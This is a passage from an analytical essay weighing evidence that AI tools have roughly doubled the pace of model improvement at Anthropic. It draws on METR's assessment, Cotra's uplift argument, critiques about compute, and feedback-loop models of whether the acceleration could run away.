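The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimates what this means for research by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work. If $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ the share of time that used to go on coding, a standard economic model gives the uplift as

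$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about this. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will move their time from coding to thinking. They would then produce eight times the code only if AI made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive, which frees up a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour explains the same output.

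The estimate is more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, or writing more because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

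The fourfold uplift, by contrast, is the median answer in a staff survey about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic polled about 130 people, many more than in its earlier surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised one of those earlier surveys for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

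In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a true fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and having staff who did everything four times as fast without it, including thinking and sitting in meetings. He considers this very unlikely. In his model, the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a fourfold uplift with the same compute would make research about 2.1 times as fast. But the Mythos Preview system card put the overall acceleration "well short of" a doubling and located it mainly in engineering, not research judgement. The survey answers were therefore probably too high, unless compute matters more than Greenblatt assumes.

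The system card also notes that the large wins first claimed for Mythos Preview turned out to be smaller on inspection. People seem to overestimate how much AI helps on individual projects as well as on average, which is a good reason to measure the models a lab produces instead of asking its staff how much AI helped.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff investigated this inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted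 access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in their Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that there was some disagreement within the team.

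The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in the year from October 2025 as it would have made in nearly two years at its earlier pace.

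Different ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent models look like a bigger advance than they are and put 1.4 nearer the truth. The second is that other developers tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would distort the comparison and might make 1.9 the better figure.

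METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in progress. It guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. It also understood that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

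Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so even readers who trust METR have reason to treat the doubling as a judgement rather than a measurement.

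### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. **Algorithms have to make up for training compute.** Capability depends on both, and growth in training compute has not accelerated. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress. Doubling the total then requires algorithms to improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
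2. **Researchers have to make up for experiment compute.** Suppose labour and experiment compute are equally important, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of each. If only labour is sped up, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes the square of that, or about four to nine times the labour.
3. **Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster.** Keeping up the new pace therefore takes an uplift that grows over time. After several months, Cotra thinks, it may have to be about tenfold.

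The third step has a large effect on the result. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both used to triple every year, and AI then doubles the pace of efficiency growth, to ninefold a year. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, research effort has to double at once and then also grow ninefold a year. Six months later it has to be about 3.5 times as large as it would have been without AI. If all of that increase comes from labour, the uplift is 3.5 squared, or about 12.

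By "tenfold" Cotra means that it is as if everyone at Anthropic experienced ten days for each day that passed outside. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold uplift from the company's internal models. This fits her estimate surprisingly well, but people have overestimated AI's help before.

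Cotra's argument also amplifies any error in its starting point. If AI progress were only 1.4 times as fast as before, and algorithms had supplied half of it, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. The second step would then give an uplift of about 3 instead of 4 to 9. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the second step. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If both labour and experiment compute doubled, research effort would double, without the fourfold increase in labour that Cotra's argument requires. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for an increase in experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent. METR's confident statement was about training compute, so it does not rule this out.

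Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would follow if the pace doubled each time Anthropic gained as much capability as it did in the past year. The next gains of that size would then take six months, three months, six weeks and so on.

But a one-time doubling of the pace does not mean that it will keep doubling. METR's ratio compares two straight lines, so it measures one change of speed and assumes a steady pace afterwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum reanalysis, suggests that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. That would be more worrying because the pace would still be rising, but the hypothesis rests on a handful of data points with wide error bars.

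Forecasters have nevertheless taken the assessment seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. They now expect that, unless labs deliberately slow down, AI systems will probably become good enough at research in 2027 that a company would prefer them to the best human team working without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the result surprised people who were already worried about runaway self-improvement.

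### What else could explain it?

The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic got a one-off gain that OpenAI had got earlier. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

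This argument has force because OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research. If coding agents were enough to double the pace, progress in OpenAI's models should have sped up a second time too. But the public data are sparse, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't. METR agrees that something other than AI probably helped start the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons.

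Some of Anthropic's own researchers seem to favour explanations other than AI. According to dprkay, one of the 11 researchers quoted in the published assessment named hiring as the biggest factor, another named it as one of the two biggest, and a third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

Ramez Naam found no acceleration in public data. Epoch AI did find strong evidence in such data of an earlier acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models, in three of the four measures it examined. The evidence for the past year is less clear. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that capability jumped once with Mythos and then grew at its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by growth at about 1.6 times the old pace fits quite well. Naam's result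 is compatible with METR's, because a lab's best models don't appear in public data until it releases them.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. Anthropic and its competitors can train models for well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can mark. METR acknowledges that messier work may not have sped up as much. Discoveries are harder to train for, because nobody has the answer to an unsolved problem. In August 2026 METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. These records can mislead too. AI is now working through a backlog of famous problems that mathematicians have built up over decades, so the rate of discovery could rise while AI clears the backlog and then fall. The rate also depends on how much computing power labs spend on such problems.

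Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research, which weakens the objection that commercial interest inflates its estimates. It went public two weeks after METR published its assessment, and investors presumably like to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast. But its safety policy also sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it meets if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so it also has a reason to report less than a doubling. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the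 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has interests of its own, since it depends on AI companies for access. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. None of this suggests that METR inflated the result, but an assessment by people who could publish their evidence would be more convincing.

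### What follows from a doubling

If METR is right, the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck are hard to defend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if progress were limited by the scarcer input, speeding up labour without speeding up compute growth would have made little difference. Instead, labs have got a lot more out of each chip in the last two years. This is evidence against the estimate by Whitfill and Wu in which extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra frontier-sized experiments. The evidence is weaker if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster.

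A doubling would also show that AI research need not follow the pattern seen among developers on GitHub, whose software releases grew much less than their coding. In that case, more of a lab's extra coding would evidently lead to better models, at least as measured by benchmarks.

It would not show that the loop can run away. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if people and chips keep arriving at a steady rate, a loop whose three elasticities have the product $p$ eventually makes progress $1/(1-p)$ times as fast as it would be without the loop:

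| Product of the elasticities | Eventual pace |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A loop with half the strength needed for a runaway would therefore produce the doubling that METR reports. The best-documented estimate of the product, just under 0.6, implies an eventual speedup of just under 2.5 times. A runaway loop would also pass through a doubling, so we can't tell the weaker loop from a runaway by the speed at one moment.

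Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by examining each stage of the loop. He now thinks that better models add much more to research labour than he had believed, so he expects full automation sooner. He has changed his mind less about whether progress would then accelerate by itself. He always thought compute was more likely to become a bottleneck at higher levels of labour than immediately, and that could still happen. Many algorithmic gains may also depend on larger training runs. He thinks the evidence "still could go either way".

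The assessment also doesn't refute the claim that AI can't do research by itself, because people at Anthropic were still directing the work. Agents that fail to invent a training method, as in InnovationEval, could still double the pace by doing the engineering for people who can. The assessment doesn't refute those who expect only narrow acceleration either, since most of the measured tasks have clear answers.

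If the pace doubled again while staff and compute grew no faster than before, the sceptics' position would be much harder to defend. A late gain from reinforcement learning could hardly explain the second doubling, because OpenAI seems to have got only one doubling from reinforcement learning. The loop would need a strength of at least 0.75 to sustain that pace, and a second doubling that took less time than the first would suggest the pace was still rising. A fall back towards the old pace would support the sceptics. If AI kept making researchers more productive while progress slowed, the likely cause would be limited compute or the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If researchers' productivity stopped rising too, newer models would be adding too little to the loop.

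The difference should show up fairly soon. Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of METR's chart. Six more months at that pace would add about 15 points, compared with 8 at the old pace and 29 if the pace doubled again. The main obstacle to seeing the difference may be the benchmarks. Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.
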